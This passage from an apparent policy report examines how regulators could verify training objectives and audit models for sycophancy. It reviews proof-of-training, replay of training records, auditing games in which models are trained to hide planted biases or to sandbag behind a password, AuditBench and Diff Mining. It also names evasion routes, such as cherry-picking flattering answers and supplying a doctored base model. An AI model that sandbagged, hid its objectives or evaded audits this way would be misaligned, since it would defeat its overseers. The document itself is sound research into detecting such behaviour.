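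*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by proving properties of the finished model only. The trainer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses test texts, so the trainer can't adjust the model to suit them. For a model with 13 billion weights, proving the operations that the researchers measured took 131 seconds, and checking the proof took less than half a second. Such proofs could support a behaviour rule, since a provider could show how a secret model performs on the auditor's texts, but they can't show what the training rewarded.

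A chip with suitable security features can sign a statement of which code it ran. In Shavit's plan, chips also save occasional snapshots of the weights in their memory, and the owner has to produce a training record that accounts for each snapshot. Because someone with physical access can tamper with a chip, inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. Shavit calculates that for an owner of 100,000 chips, about 770 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run of roughly 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. The plan doesn't cover small training runs or fine-tuning of existing models, either of which could be enough to make an assistant sycophantic.

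| Method | Largest model with a reported result | Reported cost | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot-checks with a reference run (Nguyen and colleagues) | 0.5 million weights | 1.5 to 2.3 times one retraining | Tiny models |
| Sealed records and replay (Xia and colleagues) | 7 billion in a full audit, 14 billion in replay tests | Depends on the number of checks | Fine-tuning only, and the auditor sees the data |
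| Fingerprints with occasional replay (Liu and Sharma) | 2 billion | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory | Relies on a protected program on the trainer's machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof of each update (cited by Liu and Sharma) | 10 million | Just under a second per update | Too slow for large models |
| Zero-knowledge proof about the finished model (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the operations measured | Says nothing about the training process |
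| Chip snapshots and inspections (Shavit) | None | Not measured | A design that nobody has built |

### Reinforcement learning

In their experiments, Xia, Nguyen and Liu and their colleagues all trained models on data supplied from outside. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training data during training, so the provider can't hash the data in advance. Shavit says it isn't obvious how to extend advance commitments to this case. Baker and colleagues add that the data can't be put in a random order beforehand either, which removes one of the best defences against forgery.

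An auditor can still check the weight update in the usual way, by replaying it from the recorded answers and their scores. The update is an ordinary calculation, so the replay should reproduce it.

Checking that the model wrote those answers is harder. The model picks words at random, so to reproduce an answer the auditor needs the seed of the random number generator as well as the checkpoint. Even then, one rounding difference can change a word and everything after it. The auditor could instead feed the recorded answer through the checkpoint and confirm that the model gave each word a reasonable probability. But a provider could generate ten answers and keep only the most flattering, and that answer would still pass. Baker and colleagues mention making outputs depend on a value that the verifier supplies, to prove when the provider generated them. If that value also fixed the seeds, and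 the record had to include every answer, the provider would have much less freedom to choose which answers the auditor sees.

If the grader that produced the scores is a program or a model whose weights the provider holds, the provider can commit to it by hash and the auditor can run it again. If the grader is another company's online service, that company may have changed or withdrawn it by the time of the audit, so the provider should have to keep a copy of each verdict, signed by that company.

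Replaying a training run cannot reproduce the human judgments that went into it. A replay can confirm that a recorded thumbs-up entered the reward, but not that a user gave it. It also cannot show whether paid raters judged accuracy or charm. Because the sycophancy law mainly concerns human approval, an auditor has to check the source of the ratings by other means, such as contracts, raters' instructions and interviews.

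### What is ready now

Three recent reports assess how much of this a government could use, although two are about agreements between countries and the third is about the amount of computing used in training.

Baker and colleagues outline six largely independent ways of verifying rules on large-scale AI: security features in chips, devices that tap the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The last three could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation. They judge that the first three will probably remain open to circumvention until research and infrastructure advance substantially. Re-execution belongs to this less mature group, since verification with sensors relies on it to confirm that the declared training accounts for the computing measured.

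*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, similarly classifies rules on computations in data centres as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort. One verification scheme would require special verification hardware in data centres and a jointly verified data centre that can safely process each side's secrets. The estimate rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that states will want to verify even very sensitive uses of AI.

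A national regulator has an easier job than a rival state because it can demand records, punish false statements and send inspectors into a company's offices. Waiting five years for secure hardware therefore makes less sense for a domestic sycophancy law than for a treaty.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a report for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) studied how to verify the amount of computing that providers report under the AI Act. They consider it highly feasible to compare estimates based on hardware use with estimates based on the model's size and training data. A more than tenfold discrepancy would be evidence of a breach. Cloud companies could confirm the figures from their own records, but this would need foreign cooperation because about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. They write that the technology for complete verification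 through hardware "is not available yet".

Comparing computing totals would do little to enforce a rule on training objectives. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so an undeclared round of training on approval ratings that used 1% of the computing would be too small to detect this way. An employee who knew about the extra round would be a much better source of evidence. Erben and colleagues note that the AI Act already extends EU whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the Act.

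For the sycophancy law, a regulator could begin with duties that need no new technology. Providers would deposit hashes of their reward code, grader versions, data and checkpoints as training proceeds, and keep the original files. The regulator could re-run a sample of the post-training segments on the provider's machines under supervision, or on a trusted cluster once one exists. Even before anyone can check a full run, the hashes would prevent a provider from rewriting its records after a scandal.

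### A faithful run of a bad objective

A successful replay establishes that the provider did what it declared. If it declared a reward that gave half the weight to users' thumbs-up ratings and trained exactly as declared, every segment would match. Xia and colleagues state that their audit cannot detect harmful data that the trainer declared. Baker and colleagues say more generally that a separate analysis has to show whether a technical rule achieves its policy purpose.

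Verification is therefore most useful for the process rule, because a confirmed record is good evidence of whether the provider followed that rule. It proves very little about whether the model meets the 2% or 1% ceiling on false affirmations. An auditor could have re-run every training step in the digit task by Moya and colleagues and found a perfect match, even though the finished model was almost always wrong.

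## Inferring the objective from the trained model

An auditor who has no training records, or doesn't trust them, can examine the finished model and try to infer what its training favoured. This can also reveal habits that the provider never intended and so never recorded. For the sycophancy law, the auditor would look for signs that an assistant had learned to seek users' approval.

Commercial models are poor test cases for such methods because nobody knows for certain what they have learned. Researchers therefore run auditing games, in which they plant an objective in a model and see whether people who don't know what it is can find it.

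### A model with 52 invented biases

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the auditing game that most later work builds on. They trained a language model to treat as true 52 false claims about what reward models rate highly, and to exploit those supposed preferences. They then trained it to hide these biases. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the claims, including that reward models rate recipes more highly if they contain chocolate, even when it is completely inappropriate, and that they rate responses more highly if a chemical element's name is followed by its atomic number in brackets.

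*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams tried to work out a model's objective without being told what it had learned, and three succeeded. Kocher and colleagues add that not every team succeeded even after tens of hours of work. With so few teams, the result is compatible with a true success rate from 19% to 99%.

The study used two techniques that rely on the markers showing a chat model where the user's and assistant's turns begin. In user persona sampling, the auditor stops after the marker that opens the user's turn and lets the model write what the user would say. In text completion, the auditor removes the markers and has the model continue raw text. A model trained to keep quiet as the assistant may not have learned to do so in these other roles. For example, if a provider had fine-tuned an assistant on conversations full of users with bad business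 plans, the "users" it writes might have bad business plans too.

### A game with innocent models

The teams in that game could assume that the model was hiding something. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) studies models that sandbag, which means they conceal how capable they are during a test. It also includes innocent models, to measure how often auditors wrongly accuse them.

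A red team prepared five models and trained two of them, Cedar and Oak, to do badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the researchers confirm that the models still had the skills they seemed to lack. The other three were harmless, but the red team gave two of them odd habits to confuse the auditors. Baobab used too many double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched between Greek, Chinese and Arabic while reasoning.

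The auditors, called the blue team, had the models' weights, their test transcripts and a weaker model they knew to be harmless. In the first phase they had 160 person-hours but couldn't train the models. They classified one of the five correctly. They caught Oak, missed Cedar and gave each harmless model at least a 91% chance of sandbagging. They reported being confident that only Cedar should be deployed.

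Cedar was hard to catch because the red team had trained it to imitate a real, weaker model, so its mistakes looked natural. When asked to count the musical instruments in a list, it worked through the items and answered 8. With the password, it correctly answered 11.

The blue team also used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to look for signs of deception in the models' internal activity. The probes pointed to deception in one of the sandbagging models, but they also reacted to the harmless double negatives, so the team didn't rely on them.

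In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training Cedar on a single correct answer to a test question made its scores jump, which exposed it. The team also stopped suspecting Maple, but it lowered its estimate for Oak from 93% to 49%, so it finished with two right out of five. It had run out of time to train Oak on hacking challenges, the only tasks Oak had learned to fail. Later analysis suggested that this training would probably have exposed Oak.

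Two out of five is a poor score but weak evidence that the auditors did worse than chance. Someone who flipped a coin for each model would get two or fewer right half the time, and one or none right 19% of the time. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models (including five from a practice game) and one blue team are too few for any statistical guarantee.

Removing the sandbagging was easier than detecting it. Training on one correct answer from the relevant test restored the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers do this training before they measure what a model can do. A regulator could require it without deciding whether the model was sandbagging.

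### Comparing auditors' tools on 56 models

Human auditing games are slow, and the same people can't play again once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to investigate, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One of these, Defer-To-Users, makes the model agree with users even when they are wrong, which is very close to what the sycophancy law prohibits. Others include flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests and scepticism about AI regulation.

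The researchers trained each behaviour into models in two ways. In one, the model learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In the other, it learned from 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which it had shown the behaviour. They then trained every model not to confess to its behaviour. The milder method used only examples of answers that did not reveal the behaviour, while the stricter method also penalised confessions. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of training them in and two ways of training models to hide them give the 56 models.

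The agent, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model within a fixed limit on text, then made ten guesses about the model's hidden behaviour. It succeeded if another model judged at least one guess correct. The agent ran 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus text completion with a second model writing many prompts | 58.0% |
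| Chat, plus user persona sampling with a second model writing many prompts | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus forced openings to answers, with a second model writing many prompts | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus transcripts from Petri, a tool that runs test conversations automatically | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus "honesty steering", which alters the model's internal activity to make it more candid | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals, although a provider's public service may not allow raw text completion or forced openings. Without the second model to write prompts, the same three tools did no better than ordinary chat. One reason is that the agent didn't use them enough. In two thirds of the runs where it could have used text completion, it never did.

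Some tools distracted the agent and made it perform worse. Honesty steering often produced confessions to faults the model didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. Petri's transcripts helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. With them, the agent identified Defer-To-Users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone, but it identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60 using chat alone. An auditor checking for sycophancy should therefore choose tools that help identify sycophancy, whatever their average score.

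How a behaviour was trained in mattered as much as the tool. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stricter training, it succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read the model's internal activity raised the success rate on the easiest group from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but slightly lowered it on models with the stricter training.

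Fine-tuning an assistant on flattering conversations is closer to the harder method, so the 58% average is probably too optimistic for that case. Allowing ten guesses also inflates the scores, since a regulator who wants to accuse a provider has to settle on one. Because every model in AuditBench has a hidden behavior, the benchmark's success rates don't show how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

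### Subtracting the base model

These agents have to guess which questions will bring out a hidden behaviour. Diff Mining, the method of Kocher and colleagues, avoids this by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model, the version before fine-tuning, on ordinary text. It uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives every possible next token before it converts them into probabilities. A reasonable default set-up works like this:

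1. Take 1,000 passages of general web text and use the first 30 tokens of each, which gives 30,000 positions.
2. At each position, compute both models' logits for every possible next token.
3. Subtract the base model's logit from the fine-tuned model's.
4. Keep the 100 tokens with the largest increases at that position.
5. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and report the most frequent ones.

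For a token v after a text x, the third step is:

difference(v, x) = fine-tuned logit(v, x) − base logit(v, x)

Suppose that after "My friend's business plan is", the base model gives "risky" a logit of 4.0 and "brilliant" 2.0, while the fine-tuned model gives them 3.9 and 3.1. Both models still prefer "risky", so a tester who looked only at the most probable word would see no change. Subtracting the base model's logits from the fine-tuned model's shows that "brilliant" has gained 1.1. If the logit for "brilliant" also rises after thousands of unrelated passages, the word will appear near the top of the final list.

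Kocher and colleagues tried this on an open copy of the model with 52 invented biases, built on Llama 3.3 70B. One pass over general text produced words related to at least a third of the biases, including "chocolate", "atomic" and "Kotlin", a programming language that features in one of them. The four most frequent tokens were all versions of "AI", which pointed to the common theme. The results also depended on the text used. Spanish and multilingual passages produced colour names, which matched a bias about Spanish answers, and a set of maths problems revealed a bias about writing probabilities as odds.

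A word is only a clue, however, and an auditor who sees "chocolate" still has to work out that the model adds it to recipes to please an imaginary grader. The researchers could match words to biases because they had the list of biases, and a vague word such as "math" could fit many other biases. They present the method as a first pass that gives auditors something to investigate.

Planted behaviours can be unrealistically easy to find when the fine-tuning data contains little else. The researchers therefore mixed in ordinary text, using up to two parts ordinary text to one part planted material. At every ratio, Diff Mining produced more relevant tokens than an earlier method based on the models' internal activity. An AI agent given these tokens was also better at describing what the model had been trained on.

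A model may have learned several things at once, so Kocher and colleagues also grouped tokens that tend to rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on false facts about cake baking and about comments in computer code, the grouping produced separate groups for baking and code. A third group consisted almost entirely of words in capitals, because the training documents had headings in capitals. An auditor could easily mistake an accident like this for part of an objective.

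The auditor needs both the base model and the finished one, and both must split text into tokens the same way. Diff Mining doesn't require the weights, but it needs each model's scores for the whole vocabulary, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show. For a closed model, the provider has to supply all this. A dishonest provider could hand over a "base" model that already flatters users, so that subtracting one model's scores from the other's hides the flattery. If the provider deposited hashes of its checkpoints during training, the auditor can confirm that it received the right base model.

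Sycophancy may also be harder to find this way than a fondness for chocolate, because its signs are common words such as "yes" and "great". An assistant could use these more often just because it has become politer. The auditor could run the comparison separately on conversations in which users make false claims and those in which they make true ones. If words of agreement become equally more frequent in both, the model has probably become more agreeable whether or not the user is right.

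### Recovering a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain observed behaviour. For a language model, the usual procedure is to collect the model's answers to the same prompts before and after training, then fit a scoring function that ranks the later answers higher. If that function gives high scores to flattery, training may have rewarded flattery.

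In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) inferred rewards from two small models, with 70 million and 410 million weights, that they had trained to avoid toxic language. The inferred rewards separated toxic from non-toxic comments with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger (the paper's abstract gives a maximum of 85%). They then used these rewards to train new models. At the smaller size, the chance of a toxic output fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, slightly below the 6.7% achieved with the original reward. At the larger size, neither reward made much difference.

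The researchers already knew that the objective concerned toxicity, and they fitted the reward to examples of toxic and non-toxic text. The experiment therefore shows that an auditor may be able to confirm a suspected objective, which is much easier than finding one that nobody suspects.

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) split a recovered reward into separate features, so that an auditor can see what contributes to a high score. They train one network to pick out the trained model's answer from a set whose other answers come from the earlier model. A second network divides the first network's score into contributions from individual features. The auditor then looks for features that contribute unusually heavily to the scores of answers already known to exploit the reward, such as needlessly long ones. They report a correlation of 0.89 between recovered and true rewards, and over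 90% precision in identifying the features involved in reward hacking. The method again needs some known examples of the fault.

### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even with unlimited answers from a model, an auditor can't recover its exact reward. The reason lies in how training uses the reward. Developers usually maximise the reward minus a penalty for drifting from the earlier model, with a number β setting the size of the penalty. If training fully succeeds, the probability of each answer is:

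trained probability = earlier probability × e^(reward / β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1, so it is the same for every answer to the prompt. Rearranging gives the reward:

reward = β × log(trained probability / earlier probability) + β × log Z

An auditor can estimate the ratio of the two models' probabilities but cannot determine β from their answers. The answers also don't determine the last term, which can be any number that is the same for every answer to the prompt.

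Suppose a user says that antibiotics cure flu. Before training, the assistant agrees half the time and corrects the user the other half. After training, it agrees 80% of the time. Each of these rewards would produce exactly that change.

| Reward for agreeing | Reward for correcting | β | Chance of agreeing after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| 0 | −1.39 | 1 | 80% |
| 101.39 | 100 | 1 | 80% |
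| 13.9 | 0 | 10 | 80% |

The first row looks like a reward for flattery, and the second like a penalty for honesty. The third seems to reward flattery and honesty almost equally. The fourth appears to reward flattery ten times as much as the first, but its penalty for drifting is also ten times as large. If the law prohibited "rewarding" agreement with false claims, the provider's lawyers could point to the second row, where agreement earns nothing. A drafter can avoid this by prohibiting a higher reward for agreeing with a false claim than for correcting it, because agreeing earns more in all four rows.

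Reward shaping, in which developers add points for intermediate steps to make training faster, sometimes creates another ambiguity. For example, an assistant might earn 5 extra points if its first reply compliments the user, then lose 5 points at its second reply if it did so. As long as every conversation has a second reply and later points count as much as earlier ones, the bonus and the deduction cancel out. The best behaviour is therefore the same as it would be without them, and nobody could infer from it that the bonus existed. An auditor reading the reward code would see the bonus, but would also have to notice the deduction to realise that the bonus has no net effect.

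The choice of prompts can also hide the difference between two objectives. If users in the sample make only true claims, a reward for accuracy and a reward for agreement explain the model's answers equally well. The auditor can distinguish the two by adding prompts with false claims, but only after thinking of both explanations.

Joselowitz and colleagues saw this kind of ambiguity in practice. They saved 60 versions of the recovered reward during fitting and compared eight that classified comments about equally well. Some mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded harmless text. They regard the variety as a strength because a developer can choose the version that suits the task, but it is a serious weakness for a regulator trying to establish what a provider actually rewarded.

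In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) estimate a range of plausible rewards instead of a single one. They add evidence in five rounds and check that the range narrows. On models with up to 8 billion weights, the recovered reward was higher for the detoxified model's answer than for the earlier model's in 75% to 77% of cases. On a separate helpfulness task, the figure was about 73%.

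The researchers also tested whether a recovered reward was good enough to train a new model. The model trained on the first round's reward hacked it by writing fragments such as "Edit. And" to avoid toxic words. Rewards from later rounds produced fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward. Good accuracy doesn't show that the range of possible rewards has narrowed enough. Fitting in one round gave nearly the same accuracy as fitting in five (76.0% and 75.2%) but left a much wider range.

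An auditor can use the width of the range to judge where the result may be unreliable. When the researchers added irrelevant keywords to some prompts, uncertainty about the reward distinguished the affected answers from the rest fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88. An ordinary toxicity score did little better than guessing. But the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text. If those features don't capture the difference between a kind correction and a flattering evasion, the range can narrow around the wrong value.

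### What a regulator could do with a finding

False positives are a serious risk because most models probably don't have the particular objective an auditor is looking for. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models have been trained to flatter. An auditing tool catches 58% of them, the best average in AuditBench, and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It then flags 124 models, of which only 29, fewer than one in four, were trained to flatter. The 10% is an assumption, and the auditors testing for sandbagging had a far higher false positive rate, flagging all three harmless models.

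A regulator should therefore treat a finding as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a breach. If Diff Mining turns up words of praise, the auditor can write paired prompts and count how often the assistant affirms false claims. The prompts must be new, because the ones that suggested the guess will seem to confirm it. Testing many guesses also produces false confirmations. If the auditor tests ten wrong guesses and each has a 5% chance of looking right, there is a 40% chance that at least one will. Cutting the chance for each guess to 0.5% reduces this to about 5%.

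Even a confirmed habit doesn't show that the provider rewarded it, since the model may have learned it in pretraining or from its fine-tuning examples. The regulator still needs the training records to prove a breach of the process rule.

We don't know how well results from planted behaviours apply to habits that arise naturally. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning leaves traces in a small part of the model, which may make planted behaviours easier to find. But Taylor and colleagues note that training a model directly to sandbag may make it harder to catch than a model that learned to sandbag by accident, because the directly trained model never has to reason about the plan in its chain of thought. The sycophancy in the GPT‑4o update was accidental, nobody had trained the model to hide it, and users noticed it within days. A slight tendency to agree with people about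 their health would be a better test of these methods, but researchers would first need to know that a model had it.

Failing to find an objective is weak evidence that there isn't one. In the example with 1,000 models, the tool clears 876, of which 21 were trained to flatter. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a model was trained to flatter from 5% to 2.4%. If the models were as hard to audit as the hardest group in AuditBench, where about 22% of runs succeeded, the chance would fall only to 4.4%. A clean result could be even less informative if the model detects that it is being tested.

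Repeating the same search may add little, because a method that misses a behaviour once will often miss it again. Using only ordinary chat, the AuditBench agent identified one model's opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. When it also had a tool that describes the model's internal activity in words, it succeeded in 14 of 16. An auditor should therefore spend any extra time on different methods.

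A regulator can run a small auditing game on the provider's own model to measure how reliable a clean audit result is. A third party would train ten copies to flatter users and hide it, give ten others harmless quirks, and mix them up before handing them to the auditors. If the auditors found all ten flatterers, the regulator could be 95% confident that they catch at least 74% of models trained in that way. If they flagged none of the others, it could be equally confident that they falsely accuse fewer than 26% of similar models. The flatterers should include some that learned from conversations and were strictly trained not to confess, because finding only the easy ones wouldn't show that the auditors could find a well-hidden objective.
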